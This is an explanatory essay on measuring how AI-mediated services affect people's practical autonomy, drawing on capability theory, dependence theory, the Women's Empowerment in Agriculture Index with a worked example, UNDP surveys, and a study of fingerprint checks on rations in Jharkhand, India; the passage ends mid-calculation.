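# Measuring the loss of human autonomy when essential services run through AI

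## What practical autonomy is and what can be measured

Practical autonomy is the range of things a person can actually do and choose, given their resources, skills and available alternatives. Many people now exercise part of it through AI-mediated services, in which an automated system sits between a person and what they need and ranks, verifies, matches, prices or decides. Examples include search engines that order results and staffing apps that assign shifts. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), but adoption in the global South lags far behind the North. These figures measure how many people use AI, not whether those people have more or fewer options than before.

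A warehouse worker might order groceries through one app, arrange travel through another, read news that a feed selects for her and get her shifts from a staffing platform. Some years ago she would have walked to a market, taken a bus, bought a newspaper and phoned a supervisor. This change in habits is not a loss in itself. If she can still do all of those things but prefers her phone, she has gained a choice. She has lost something if the market has closed and the grocery app rejects her card, or if the platform cuts her shifts over a rating she cannot contest. The apps' usage records could look much the same in both cases until something goes wrong.

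### Options, feelings and values

Philosophers usually mean more by "autonomy" than a range of options. *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2022) divides it into authenticity and agency. A person has authenticity when the beliefs and values she acts on are her own rather than products of manipulation or distortion. She has agency when she can act on them, which requires meaningful options. On Prunkl's account, AI can damage agency by removing opportunities (as when a biased algorithm keeps patients from health care), restricting liberties, wearing down the competence to decide, or overriding people for their own good. Practical autonomy corresponds roughly to agency in this scheme, including the skills needed to use an option.

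A person can have either one without the other. The warehouse worker may have access to every newspaper in the city and still hold opinions formed through manipulation by her feed. Or she may know exactly what she wants but have only one employer who can provide it. The two cases require different evidence. Prunkl argues that to find out whether a system manipulates its users, researchers have to test whether people endorse their decisions after critical reflection, because observing behaviour is not enough. Assessing agency requires a value judgement, which data alone cannot settle, about which freedoms and opportunities are essential.

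Psychologists treat the feeling of autonomy, the experience of acting by one's own choice, as a need, and link it to motivation and wellbeing. *Supporting Human Autonomy in AI Systems*, by Rafael Calvo and colleagues, applies a model with six spheres of technology experience to an AI video recommender, because the effects in one sphere can contradict those in another. A viewer may feel in full control of each click and still regret how she spent the evening. Feelings are worth measuring, but they are a poor guide to what options people have. A person can feel free when she has few options, or feel trapped because nobody has told her about a bus she could take.

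### Capability and functioning

Most measures of real opportunity rely on a distinction between functionings and capabilities drawn by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being fed or getting to work. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve something one has reason to value. In a 2009 passage that the blog post *The helicopter view* (2014) quotes, Sen emphasized the "actual ability to do the different things a person has reason to value".

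A capability is a real freedom, which takes more than a formal right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the case of a woman who has the right to vote and whom nobody would stop, but who lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no car or other transport. She has the formal freedom to vote but lacks the capability. Another woman lives next door to the polling station and stays at home on election day, so she has the capability without the functioning, which is actually voting. A turnout register would record that neither woman voted.

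Knowing what resources people have is not enough either, because people differ in what they can do with them. In Sen's example, a wheelchair user with the same income as an able-bodied person can reach fewer places and must also spend part of that income on the wheelchair. "Conversion factors" are the personal, social and environmental conditions that cause such differences. Language is one such factor for AI-mediated services. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and the United Nations panel found that even models built on dozens of them perform well in only a small subset. Two people with identical phones and the same free assistant can therefore have quite different opportunities.

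Simply counting options doesn't help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the ability to choose between two equally good brands of washing liquid, which adds little to anyone's life. Choosing among five grocery apps that all deliver from one warehouse is similar.

Capabilities are hard to measure because companies and statistical offices record functionings, such as meals, trips and hours worked, but not what people could have done instead. Researchers have to infer that by asking people, surveying the alternatives around them, or finding times when the usual service disappears.

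### Exit, voice and dependence

A person can do more about a bad service when she has somewhere else to go. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit, which means leaving a declining supplier or organisation, from voice, which means complaining or organising to change it from within. A customer's complaint carries more weight if she could credibly leave, but when leaving is easy, many dissatisfied people leave without complaining. Few complaints may therefore mean that people are content, that the unhappy ones have left, or that those who remain see no point in complaining.

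An exit option is an alternative a person could actually use if they left or lost the service. Losing the service matters as much as leaving it, since an outage or a suspended account gives the person no time to prepare. The switching cost is the money, time, effort or standing a person gives up by moving to the alternative. For the warehouse worker, it might be a record of 400 completed shifts that a rival platform would ignore. Lock-in is staying with a service because switching costs are high rather than because one prefers it.

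A person's dependence on a provider combines how much they need what the provider controls with how hard it is to get elsewhere. The sociologist Richard Emerson proposed in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that the dependence of actor A on actor B rises with A's "motivational investment" in goals that B controls, and falls with the availability of those goals outside the relation. He insisted on including the drawbacks of the alternatives, so an employee with other job offers nearby depends less on her employer than one whose only other offer requires a long commute. Emerson wrote of direct and inverse proportion but left the exact function to empirical research, so his definition shows whether each factor raises or lowers dependence but doesn't provide a formula for scoring it.

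He then equated power with the other side's dependence. In his notation

$$P_{ab} = D_{ba}$$

the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A. Power here is a potential, the amount of resistance that A could overcome. It becomes visible only when A demands something that B does not want to give. A staffing company may treat its workers well for years, and then lower its rates by a tenth and find that nearly everyone stays. The workers' dependence was there before the cut. A researcher who had looked only for grievances would have missed it.

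Emerson also describes four ways an unequal relation can change. The weaker side can come to care less about what the stronger side provides, or find another source for it. The stronger side can come to value the weaker side more, or lose its own alternatives, as an employer does when workers form a coalition. Of these changes, only finding another source of work gives the warehouse worker an exit option, while a coalition gives her something closer to what Hirschman calls voice.

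How much someone uses a service is a different quantity. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026), a paper on emotional-support chatbots, defines a proxy for dependency risk as the share of occasions on which a person turns to the system:

$$\frac{N_{\text{AI}}}{N_{\text{AI}} + N_{\text{self}} + N_{\text{human}}}$$

The other two terms in the denominator count the occasions she handles alone or with other people. The paper treats the ratio as a measure of exposure, to be read together with changes in what the person can do, her ownership of decisions and her access to human support. The same caution applies to transport. If the worker makes 45 of her 50 monthly trips by ride app, her share is 0.9. A neighbour with a bus stop outside the door may also score 0.9, but depends on the company far less by Emerson's definition.

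### Six kinds of measure

Researchers have studied practical autonomy in several ways. The table applies six kinds of measure to the warehouse worker. One concerns exclusion errors, in which someone is refused a service they are entitled to.

| Kind of measure | What a researcher would record | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities held | What she could do this week if she chose: buy fresh food, reach work, turn down a shift | It depends on who drew up the list and where they put the thresholds |
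| Refusals suffered | How often a system turns her away from something she is entitled to | People who have stopped applying produce no refusals |
| Alternatives available | Shops, routes, employers and news sources within her reach | An alternative may cost too much, or depend on the same supplier |
| Willingness and cost to switch | What payment would persuade her to change apps, and what she would lose by it | Staying may reflect preference, habit or lock-in |
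| Skill without the tool | How well she does a task after AI assistance has gone | A single test cannot separate a passing lapse from a lasting one |
| Influence over decisions | Whether she can contest or change the rules that allot shifts | A complaints procedure may exist and alter nothing |

Opportunities can be measured with a counting index, a score that counts the areas in which a person falls below a set threshold. A removal test measures a person's skill without the tool.

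These measures need not agree. Emerson held that a theoretical concept has no single proper operational definition, and that there is no reason to expect different definitions to give correlated results in the same setting. That is reasonable for autonomy, which has many parts, but a researcher who accepts any pattern of results can never find out that a measure was bad. It is safer to say in advance which part of autonomy a figure should capture and what would count as a fall in it.

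### Baselines, adaptation and gains

Every such figure needs a baseline, either an earlier state or an alternative, and the choice can reverse the finding. Suppose that in 2019 the worker had two ways home after a late shift, a night bus and a colleague's car. By 2026 a ride app has arrived, the bus company has cut the route and the colleague has moved away. On an ordinary night she is better off than in 2019 because she can leave whenever she likes, but when the app fails she has no way home instead of two. An average over the year would hide that loss. Neither comparison shows that the app caused the change. The bus company might have cut the route anyway, and checking this would require a comparable town without the app.

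A right to leave a service is little use without a workable alternative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point mainly about organisations, which can keep the legal authority and the physical means to switch off an AI system and still be unable to do without it. On this view, what matters is whether people can reverse the delegation in practice. Independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested changeover procedures make that easier. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it suggests using what a person could do tomorrow if the service stopped today as a baseline.

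Adaptation is harder to deal with. People often stop wanting what they cannot get. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* describes people who are objectively very sick but say, and believe, that their health is fine, so a satisfaction survey would record no problem. Prunkl thinks recommendation algorithms may have the same effect by preselecting options, so that people's tastes narrow to match. Prunkl cites early studies that suggest this.

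*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) describes an extreme form of autonomy loss called "preference inversion", in which a person prefers to keep delegating a task, can no longer do it unaided to a given standard, and discounts or denies the loss. This is a prediction of the paper's theory, so it is not evidence of how often preference inversion occurs. An opinion survey alone cannot detect the condition, because detecting it also requires testing the person's skill and comparing the result with what they believe about it.

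Adaptation also distorts measures of dependence. Under Emerson's definition, a person becomes less dependent when she cares less about what the other side controls. If the worker gives up hope of regular daytime shifts, her measured dependence on the platform falls, although she has no more options than before. Emerson described a related process, "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes her values so that the stronger party's demands hurt less, though the imbalance between them can remain unchanged. Recording opportunities directly avoids some of this distortion, but it lets an outsider decide which opportunities matter. People also sometimes just change their minds, and a driver who has forgotten the street map and does not miss it may have lost nothing she has reason to value.

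Reliance can also bring large gains. A blind person who starts to travel alone by driverless taxi may depend heavily on one company but reach places she couldn't reach before without a companion. Her dependence and her practical autonomy have both increased. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, make a similar point about a programmer who loses some ability to write code alone but produces better code with an AI assistant. Depending on help with one task often gives a person more autonomy in pursuing a larger goal. They worry much more about people losing the ability to make decisions and to control their own values. They also argue that autonomy can fall in one domain and stay intact in others, which is a good reason to measure autonomy separately in food, transport, information and work before combining the results.

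*Beyond Feeling Better* proposes that reliance can leave a person in charge when she chooses or endorses the guidance, steers the work by her own goals and evaluates the output before adopting it. The last condition is hard to meet because, as Buijsman and colleagues point out, most AI systems give no reliable sign that a particular output is wrong, whereas a broken shovel looks broken. The conditions also leave out the main risk for the blind passenger, who can judge every ride perfectly well and still have no way home if the company leaves the city. Her new mobility and her missing exit option should be recorded separately, because a single net score would let one cancel the other.

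### Two international assessments

Two expert bodies reviewed the evidence on AI and autonomy in 2026, and both found it limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was written with guidance from more than 100 experts. Prunkl was one of its two lead writers, and it defines autonomy along similar lines, as authenticity and agency, with competence supporting both. Most of the findings it collects concern competence. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people checking AI-suggested annotations were less likely to correct the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. A study of 666 people linked heavier use of AI tools to lower scores on a self-assessment of critical thinking, but the causation could run in either direction. Some studies of companion chatbots report more loneliness among heavy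 users, and others report less.

Bengio and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to the lack of an agreed definition of autonomy in interactions with AI, and partly to companies' control of usage data, which outside researchers can rarely see. Few studies follow people for long, so it is hard to tell whether a change in behaviour is a temporary adjustment to a new tool or a lasting shift. Bengio and colleagues consider it highly speculative that individual losses might add up to wider social effects, and note that methods for detecting such effects are lacking.

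The United Nations panel, which the General Assembly established in 2025, reached a similar view in July 2026. It described the evidence on autonomy as still emerging and said that the available snapshots (engagement metrics, documented harms and case studies) do not capture the "cumulative trajectory". It also saw large possible gains, including better assistive technology. The two bodies' conclusions are not fully independent, because Yoshua Bengio chaired the first and co-chairs the second, and the panel cites the earlier report. Both focus on general-purpose AI such as chatbots. Evidence about a refused ration, a stranded passenger or a worker who cannot take her ratings elsewhere comes mostly from research on welfare, transport and labour, much of which never uses the word "autonomy".

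## An existing index of autonomy: women's empowerment in agriculture

Since 2012, development economists have used the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index (WEAI) to measure something close to practical autonomy among women who farm. Like anyone measuring autonomy, the index's designers had to turn what people could do, rather than what they did, into a number they could compare across places and years.

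### Counting options

The obvious approach is to list a person's options and count them. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed that three simple axioms leave no other approach. They looked for a consistent way to rank sets of options by the freedom of choice that each set offers, and assumed that:

- two sets with one option each offer equal freedom, because neither leaves any choice;
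- two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone;
- adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they rank against each other.

The only ranking that satisfies all three is by the number of options.

For example, suppose one person can get home by night bus or in a colleague's car, and another can use either of two ride apps that send the same taxis. By the first axiom, the bus alone ranks equal to the first app alone. By the third axiom, they stay equal when the car is added to both, so "bus and car" ranks equal to "first app and car". The car alone likewise ranks equal to the second app alone, and adding the first app to both again keeps them equal, so "first app and car" ranks equal to "both apps". The bus and the car therefore offer exactly as much freedom as the two apps, even though both apps would fail at the same moment.

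Pattanaik and Xu did not recommend counting options. They thought the third axiom was probably at fault, because it ignores how similar the new option is to those already in the set. Sen objected that a measure of freedom must reflect how much the person values the options as well as how varied they are. On a simple count, three jobs a worker considers dreadful give her as much freedom as three she considers excellent. Fixing the count requires deciding what each option is worth and how different two options must be to count separately, and theorists have not agreed on how to do that.

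### How the index works

The US government commissioned the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index (WEAI) for Feed the Future, its programme on agriculture and hunger. The index sets a minimum for each of ten things that matter to someone who farms and records whether a person reaches it, rather than ranking whole sets of options. Interviewers question the main woman and the main man of each household. *The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index* (Alkire, Meinzen-Dick and colleagues, 2013) describes how the index was built and piloted in parts of Bangladesh, Guatemala and Uganda.

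The ten indicators fall into five domains, which the US Agency for International Development drew up to match its programme priorities. Each domain carries a fifth of the weight, split equally among its indicators.

| Domain | Indicator | Weight | Minimum for "adequate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Input in productive decisions | 1/10 | Has some say, or feels she could, in at least two types of decision |
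| Production | Autonomy in production | 1/10 | Acts more from her own values than from pressure in at least one area |
| Resources | Ownership of assets | 1/15 | Owns at least one major asset, alone or jointly |
| Resources | Purchase, sale or transfer of assets | 1/15 | Has a say over at least one agricultural asset |
| Resources | Credit | 1/15 | Household borrowed in the past year and she took part in a decision about it |
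| Income | Control over use of income | 1/5 | Has some say over income or major spending |
| Leadership | Group membership | 1/10 | Belongs to at least one group |
| Leadership | Speaking in public | 1/10 | Can do so for at least one public purpose, even with great difficulty |
| Time | Workload | 1/10 | Worked less than 10.5 hours in the past 24 |
| Time | Leisure | 1/10 | Rates her satisfaction with free time at 5 or more out of 10 |

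Some of these questions concern capabilities in Sen's sense. A husband who leaves the household finances to his wife, but feels he could have a say if he wanted, counts as adequate. The interviewers thus distinguish someone who has handed over a decision from someone who never had a say in it. A questionnaire about AI-mediated services would need the same distinction, since many people who let an app choose their route could easily choose it themselves.

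The arithmetic follows a method that the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed for measuring poverty. Researchers first add up the weights of the indicators in which a person falls short, which gives an inadequacy score between 0 and 1:

$$c_i = \sum_j w_j I_{ij}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of indicator $j$, and $I_{ij}$ is 1 if person $i$ falls short on it and 0 otherwise. A person counts as disempowered if her score is above a cutoff $k$, which the designers set at 0.2. A woman who belongs to no group and is unhappy with her free time scores exactly 0.2 and counts as empowered. The designers then replace her score with zero, a step they call censoring, so that the index reflects only the shortfalls of people above the cutoff. If she also has no access to credit, her score rises to about 0.27, she counts as disempowered, and the index includes all three of her shortfalls.

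Next comes the share of people who are disempowered, $H$, multiplied by their average inadequacy score, $A$:

$$M_0 = H \times A$$

In the Bangladesh pilot, 61.0% of women were disempowered ($H$), and these women fell short in an average of 41.6% of the weighted indicators ($A$). Multiplying the two gives an $M_0$ of 0.254, and subtracting that from 1 gives an empowerment score of 0.746. Because $M_0$ includes $A$, it would rise if a woman who was already disempowered also lost her land, while $H$ would stay the same.

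The full WEAI gives this empowerment score a weight of 90%. The other 10% goes to a gender parity index, which compares each woman with the man in her household. Alkire and colleagues admit that the split is "somewhat arbitrary".

The designers chose the 0.2 cutoff largely for practical reasons. The index had to track progress, so the first results needed to leave room for improvement without making empowerment too easy to achieve. That is sensible for monitoring a programme, but it means the 61.0% partly reflects the designers' purposes and does not show that three in five of these women lack autonomy in an absolute sense.

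The pilots also showed why researchers measure empowerment with direct questions rather than the common proxies of schooling and wealth. In Bangladesh, 39% of women who had completed primary school were empowered, the same share as among women who had not. Half of the women in the richest fifth of households were disempowered. Income and education might be equally poor guides to how well someone could manage without an AI-mediated service.

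### Asking why people act

A woman can take part in every decision and still act mainly out of fear. For the "autonomy in production" indicator, the designers borrowed the Relative Autonomy Index, which the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed with colleagues to measure how far people act for reasons of their own. Interviewers ask how true three statements are, on a scale from 1 (never true) to 4 (always true). The respondent acts as she does because she would otherwise get into trouble ($E$), so that others won't think badly of her ($J$), or because she personally thinks it right ($V$). The score is

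$$R = 3V - 2E - J$$

and runs from −9 to 9. A respondent passes if she scores above 1 in at least one of five areas of farm work.

The warehouse worker from the previous section could answer the same questions about a night shift. If she took it because refusing always hurts her rating (4), does not care what others think (1) and has little wish to work nights (2), she scores −3. A colleague who likes night work might score 9, but the staffing platform would record both shifts as accepted.

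In *Validating an Agency-based Tool for Measuring Women's Empowerment*, Gram, Morrison and colleagues (2016) tested a longer version of the index among married women in rural Nepal. This version covered household chores, work outside the home, seeking health care and joining groups. They began with a sample of 511 women, then held think-aloud interviews with seven, who explained how they arrived at their answers.

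The women could describe their motives clearly, but their questionnaire answers often didn't reflect them. One woman strongly disagreed that she stayed at home to avoid trouble, then explained that her parents would scold her if she worked outside. None of the seven knew the formal word for "valuable". One translation of "enjoy" suggested fun and celebration, and some women took offence when interviewers used it about their work. The other suggested something closer to general goodness, and everyone agreed with statements that used it. Gram and colleagues replaced the four-point scale with yes or no, changed "other people" to "your family members" and dropped the most confusing statements.

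A more serious problem was that the responses contradicted the theory behind the index. The theory places outside pressure and inner conviction at opposite ends of a scale, so a woman who reports more of one should report less of the other. But the correlation between them was 0.64 in the sample of 511, so women under heavy pressure from their families were also more likely to say that they acted from conviction.

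Gram and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Some people may be more motivated in general. Women under pressure may feel obliged to tell an interviewer that they believe in what they do, or they may have come to believe in it, which is another form of the adaptation problem. The survey data cannot settle which is right. The formula also hides the pattern, because a woman who answers 4 to all three statements scores 0, the same as a woman who answers 1 to all three. Gram and colleagues therefore recommend reporting pressure and conviction separately, and following up with long interviews when a programme changes conviction.

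Differences between interviewers accounted for 48% of the variation in the conviction score and 39% in the pressure score. Some of this probably reflected real differences between villages, because interviewers worked in different areas. When 11 interviewers later took turns interviewing the same 12 women, using the revised questions, the figures fell to zero for conviction and 11% for pressure. Women also reported more pressure when other members of the household were present.

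The revised questionnaire worked better. In a second sample of 509 women, answers fitted the model of two motives adequately for most activities, though less well for work outside the home. A good fit shows that women answer related questions consistently, but not that a woman who says she acts from conviction is free.

In a note to the study, Gram, Morrison and colleagues describe a wife who, after thinking it over, decides to follow her husband's wish that she not take a job. Her husband determines the outcome, but she chose to let him, and the index does not settle whether that counts as autonomy. The same question arises when someone decides, after careful thought, to let an AI assistant plan her meals.

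The WEAI's designers also had trouble with these questions, and left them out of a shorter version of the index, the A-WEAI of 2015, because respondents found them hard to understand. *User Guide on the Project-level Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index (Pro-WEAI)* (Seymour, Ferguson and colleagues, 2023) explains how a third version, designed in 2018 for evaluating individual projects, brought the questions back as short stories. One character spends her income as another person tells her to, one as her family or community expects, and one as she personally thinks best. The respondent says which characters she resembles. If she resembles all three, she scores 0 and fails.

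*Organising Concepts of 'Women's Empowerment' for Measurement* contrasts the Relative Autonomy Index, which concerns people's reasons for what they already do, with a "Power Ladder" question that takes a forward-looking view of freedom. Even a perfect version of the index would therefore not measure what people could do if they lost a service. For example, a person may use a grocery app entirely by her own choice and have no other way to buy food.

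### The dispute over quick surveys

Critics doubt that questionnaires of this kind capture power at all. Tavenner and Crane (2022), in *Hitting the target and missing the point?*, argue that outsiders define the measures, validate them poorly and apply them in very different places for convenience. A development programme can then appear to meet its gender targets while undermining deeper change. They would start with qualitative research in which local people help decide what counts as empowerment.

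Gram and colleagues raise a related problem with asking who in a household makes the decisions. Decisions involve negotiation, delegation and control over what comes up for discussion, and husbands and wives often give different answers to the same question. The same problem would arise with an AI-mediated service. If a researcher asked the warehouse worker who chooses her shifts, she could truthfully say that she does, even though the platform had already decided which shifts to show her.

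The designers had answered part of this criticism in advance. In 2013, Alkire and colleagues stressed that users can take the headline figure apart to see which domain is driving it. IFPRI, the International Food Policy Research Institute, where much of the work took place, gives the formula for an indicator's share of total disempowerment:

$$\text{share}_j = \frac{w_j h_j}{M_0}$$

where $h_j$ is the proportion of all respondents who are disempowered and also fall short on indicator $j$. In the Bangladesh pilot, 61.0% of women and 59.8% of men were disempowered, which looks like near equality. The breakdown shows that lack of control over income contributed 19.5% of women's disempowerment but only 2.6% of men's. Weak leadership in the community accounted for 44.3% of men's and 30.6% of women's.

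Breaking the score down by indicator is much more informative than reporting a single number, and it answers the complaint that an index blurs everything together. But a breakdown can only cover indicators that somebody has already chosen, so the complaint about power remains. For example, no indicator in the WEAI records whether one grain buyer dictates terms to a whole village.

The designers also chose indicators partly by their results. They considered including a question about whether people felt able to change things in their community. In Bangladesh, 62.7% of women and 19.7% of men passed, the reverse of the pattern in the other two countries, and the designers dropped the question as inconsistent. They may well have been right that respondents misunderstood it. But if researchers discard indicators that give surprising results, the index will tend to confirm what they expected.

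Changing the thresholds can greatly change the share of women classed as empowered. In *A Multi-Country Validation and Sensitivity Analysis*, Seymour, Faas and colleagues (2023) applied different versions of the index to data from the same six agricultural projects in Africa and South Asia. The A-WEAI classed 57% of women as empowered, while the revised pro-WEAI, which has more indicators and stricter minimums, classed 23% as empowered. The estimated effects of the projects were also larger under the revised pro-WEAI. Using a different weighting scheme made little difference to the estimated effects.

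Other indices add to the doubt about levels. *How do women's empowerment metrics measure up?* (Bageant, Lentz and colleagues, 2024) compares five empowerment measures in a single sample of women in northern Kenya. Their correlations varied widely, and the choice of measure could greatly change which women counted as empowered. Bageant and colleagues conclude that the measures are interchangeable only if they share many of the same questions.

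An index like this is therefore more useful for following the same people over time, with the same questions, than for stating how many people are autonomous. Alkire and colleagues also expected tracking change to be more important than comparing countries. However, fixed questions can mislead when people's circumstances change. Early versions covered only decisions in agriculture, so a woman who left the family farm to run her own shop could appear to lose power. Seymour and colleagues widened the question to cover other livelihoods. Similarly, if a transport index covered only buses, a blind passenger who switched to driverless taxis could appear to lose autonomy.

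### A worked example with four services

The same method can produce an index for food, mobility, information and work. Take an invented town with five invented residents. Each of them passes in a domain if she or he could do the following next week without the usual app:

- **Food:** buy fresh food within half an hour of home.
- **Mobility:** reach work and a clinic within an hour.
- **Information:** get local news and official notices from two independent sources.
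- **Work:** replace half of current earnings within a month.

Each score in the last two columns is the sum of the weights of the domains that the resident fails. The first score weights all four domains equally, at 0.25. The second weights food at 0.4, work at 0.3, mobility at 0.2 and information at 0.1, on the view that food and income matter most.

| Resident | Food | Mobility | Information | Work | Score, equal weights | Score, unequal weights |
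|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | pass | pass | pass | pass | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | pass | pass | fail | pass | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Carla | pass | fail | fail | pass | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Dev | fail | pass | pass | fail | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Ewa | pass | fail | fail | fail | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With equal weights and the WEAI's cutoff of 0.2, everyone except Asha is disempowered, so $H$ is 4/5. Their average score is $(0.25 + 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.75)/4 = 0.50$. So $M_0$ is $0.8 \times 0.50 = 0.40$, and the town's index is 0.60. If the cutoff were raised to 0.4, Ben would no longer count as disempowered, because he lacks only a second source of news.

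| Weights | Cutoff | Share disempowered ($H$) | Average score ($A$) | $M_0$ | Index ($1 - M_0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.2 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Equal | 0.4 | 60% | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Unequal | 0.2 | 60% | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Unequal | 0.4 | 40% | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The residents' lives are identical in all four rows, yet the share classed as disempowered ranges from 80% to 40%. The index varies less, from 0.60 to 0.74. The weights also change the residents' ranking, since Ewa is worst off with equal weights and Dev with unequal ones.

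The breakdown by domain changes too. In the first row, information contributes 0.15 of the total 0.40, or 37.5%, and is the town's largest problem. In the last row, it contributes about 8%, and work contributes the most, at 46%. A council that relied on the breakdown would fund a local newspaper in the first case and a job centre in the second. The table of passes and fails doesn't depend on weights or a cutoff, so anyone who publishes such an index should also publish that table.

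Now suppose the market closes and Asha can buy food only through an app. With equal weights and a cutoff of 0.2, the index falls from 0.60 to 0.55. With a cutoff of 0.4, it does not change, because failing one domain leaves Asha below the cutoff. A high cutoff identifies people who lack several things at once, but misses the first loss that anyone else suffers. The threshold within each domain can also hide a decline. A resident who once had six food shops nearby and now has one still passes.

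Finding out whether AI caused any of these failures would again require a comparable town without the apps.

### What the United Nations measured about AI and agency

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) examined AI and human agency together in its *Human Development Report 2025* (2025). The report draws on Sen's ideas and treats the choices people have, and can realise, as essential to development. The report's best-known statistic, the Human Development Index, combines life expectancy, schooling and income, and has no component for autonomy.

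For evidence on AI, UNDP commissioned the *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025), which covered 21 countries and 36 languages. It surveyed about 1,000 people in each country between November 2024 and January 2025, mostly by telephone but online in Germany and the United States. About 20% of respondents already used AI. In countries with low, medium and high human development, about two-thirds expected to use it in education, health or work.

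Davies (2025), in *Human development has slowed but AI could save us all*, reports that 60% of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on their employment. Half also thought that their jobs could be automated, according to SweDev's *Development news*, a bulletin for development researchers. These findings are compatible, since a person can expect a machine to take over her present job and still hope for a better one.

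UNDP also examined agency more directly. Its presentation of the report *A matter of choice* compares respondents' current sense of agency with the agency they expect in a future shaped by AI. This measures feelings and expectations, and is closer to the Relative Autonomy Index than to a list of real opportunities.

The survey polled opinion and did not measure what respondents could do if an AI-mediated service refused them or shut down. A single round also cannot show change, and the figure of 20% was soon out of date. Telephone interviews miss people without a phone, who may be among those with the most to lose when a service moves online. UNDP has published the questionnaire and the data, so other researchers could repeat the questions and add some about alternatives, such as how a respondent would get food or reach work if the app she uses stopped working.

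## Food: automated identity and eligibility checks on rations in India

India's food programmes provide direct evidence of what happens when people must pass an automated check to get something they need. The country promises subsidised grain to about two-thirds of its 1.4 billion people, and separately gives food to pregnant women, nursing mothers and small children. Over the past decade, central and state governments have added automated checks of recipients' identity and eligibility. Some use AI and others use simpler automation, but a person who fails either kind can lose the food.

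Besides exclusion errors, a check can make inclusion errors, which give food to people who are not entitled to it. The exclusion rate is

$$\text{exclusion rate} = \frac{\text{entitled people who receive nothing}}{\text{all entitled people}}$$

The main measurement problem is the denominator. A ration machine logs only the people who come to the shop, so a widow who gave up after three wasted trips soon stops appearing in its records. To count her, researchers need a list of everyone entitled to rations, and they have to ask those people what they received.

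### Fingerprint checks in Jharkhand

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studied fingerprint checks in the eastern state of Jharkhand under the Public Distribution System, India's largest welfare programme. The programme entitles each member of an eligible household to 5 kg of grain a month at 80–90% below the market price. Each household had to buy from one assigned shop and could not switch to another within the programme, and few people used the complaints procedure. Dealers could make money by selling the grain elsewhere. Economists call the gap between what the government sends and what households receive "leakage".

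In August 2016 the state began giving dealers a machine linked to Aadhaar, India's national identity system, which holds people's fingerprints. The dealer typed in a ration card number, and the screen listed the household members whose Aadhaar numbers were linked to the card. The dealer selected the member who had come to the shop, and the machine scanned that person's fingerprint and compared it with the central database. After three failures, the customer could ask for a one-time password by text message. About 15% of shops had no connection, and their machines stored the print without checking it.

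The ration check is simpler automation rather than AI. The machine compares a fingerprint with the one on file and applies a fixed rule, and nobody's ration depends on a prediction. If a household had no linked identity number, the screen showed no names, and the dealer had no official way to serve the household manually.

Muralidharan and colleagues worked with the state to randomise the order of the rollout across 132 sub-districts. Eighty-seven received the machines first, and the other 45 served as a control group until the spring of 2017. Interviewers surveyed about 3,840 households from the government's list of beneficiaries, and the economists compared the answers with official records of the grain sent to each shop. By using the list, they could find people who had stopped coming to the shops, but not poor households that had never obtained a card.

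In the control group, the government sent goods worth 579 rupees per household each month, but households received only 463 rupees' worth, so about 20% did not reach them. About 15% of households got nothing in a given month. Most of these were real households that wanted the food, since at most 3% of the cards were in the names of people who did not exist ("ghosts"), and only 1% of the households that never collected said they had no need to.

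The fingerprint checks did not reduce leakage, and the value of the average household's ration fell by about one rupee, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The share of households that got nothing rose by 2.4 percentage points, though the 95% confidence interval includes zero. The evidence is much firmer for the 23% of households that had no linked Aadhaar number before the rollout. Their chance of getting nothing rose by 10 percentage points, and the average value they received fell by an eighth. These households were also poorer and less educated than the others, and the average ration alone would not have revealed their losses.

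The checks also took up more of people's time. Wasted trips to the shop doubled, from 0.13 to 0.26 per household a month, and the total cost of collecting a ration rose by 17%.

In July 2017 the state began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send each shop. Until then, it had sent enough for every registered household, regardless of how much the dealer had handed out. Under the new policy, called "reconciliation", it subtracted the grain that the dealer should still have had in stock. This requires only arithmetic. The state calculated that stock from the first day each machine was in use, but many dealers no longer had the grain, and they passed part of the shortfall on to their customers.

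| First month of reconciliation, July 2017 | Machines in use for 11 months | Machines in use for 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Average recorded stock per shop | 7,715 kg | 3,346 kg |
| Fall in value of rice and wheat sent | 37% | 19% |
| Part of that fall borne by households | 34% | 22% |
| Rise in share of people receiving nothing | 13 points | 4.3 points |

Reconciliation started everywhere at once, so this part of the study is a natural experiment without a control group. The economists compared each month with the trend over the previous six months. They also looked at sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile, and found no comparable drop.

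The study's best-known finding is that 1.5 to 2 million people lost access to their rations at some point. It adds the two episodes together. For the fingerprint checks, 2.4% of 12.3 million people comes to about 0.3 million. For the first month of reconciliation, the estimate in millions is

$$0.13 \times 12.32 + 0.043 \times 2.77 \approx 1.7$$

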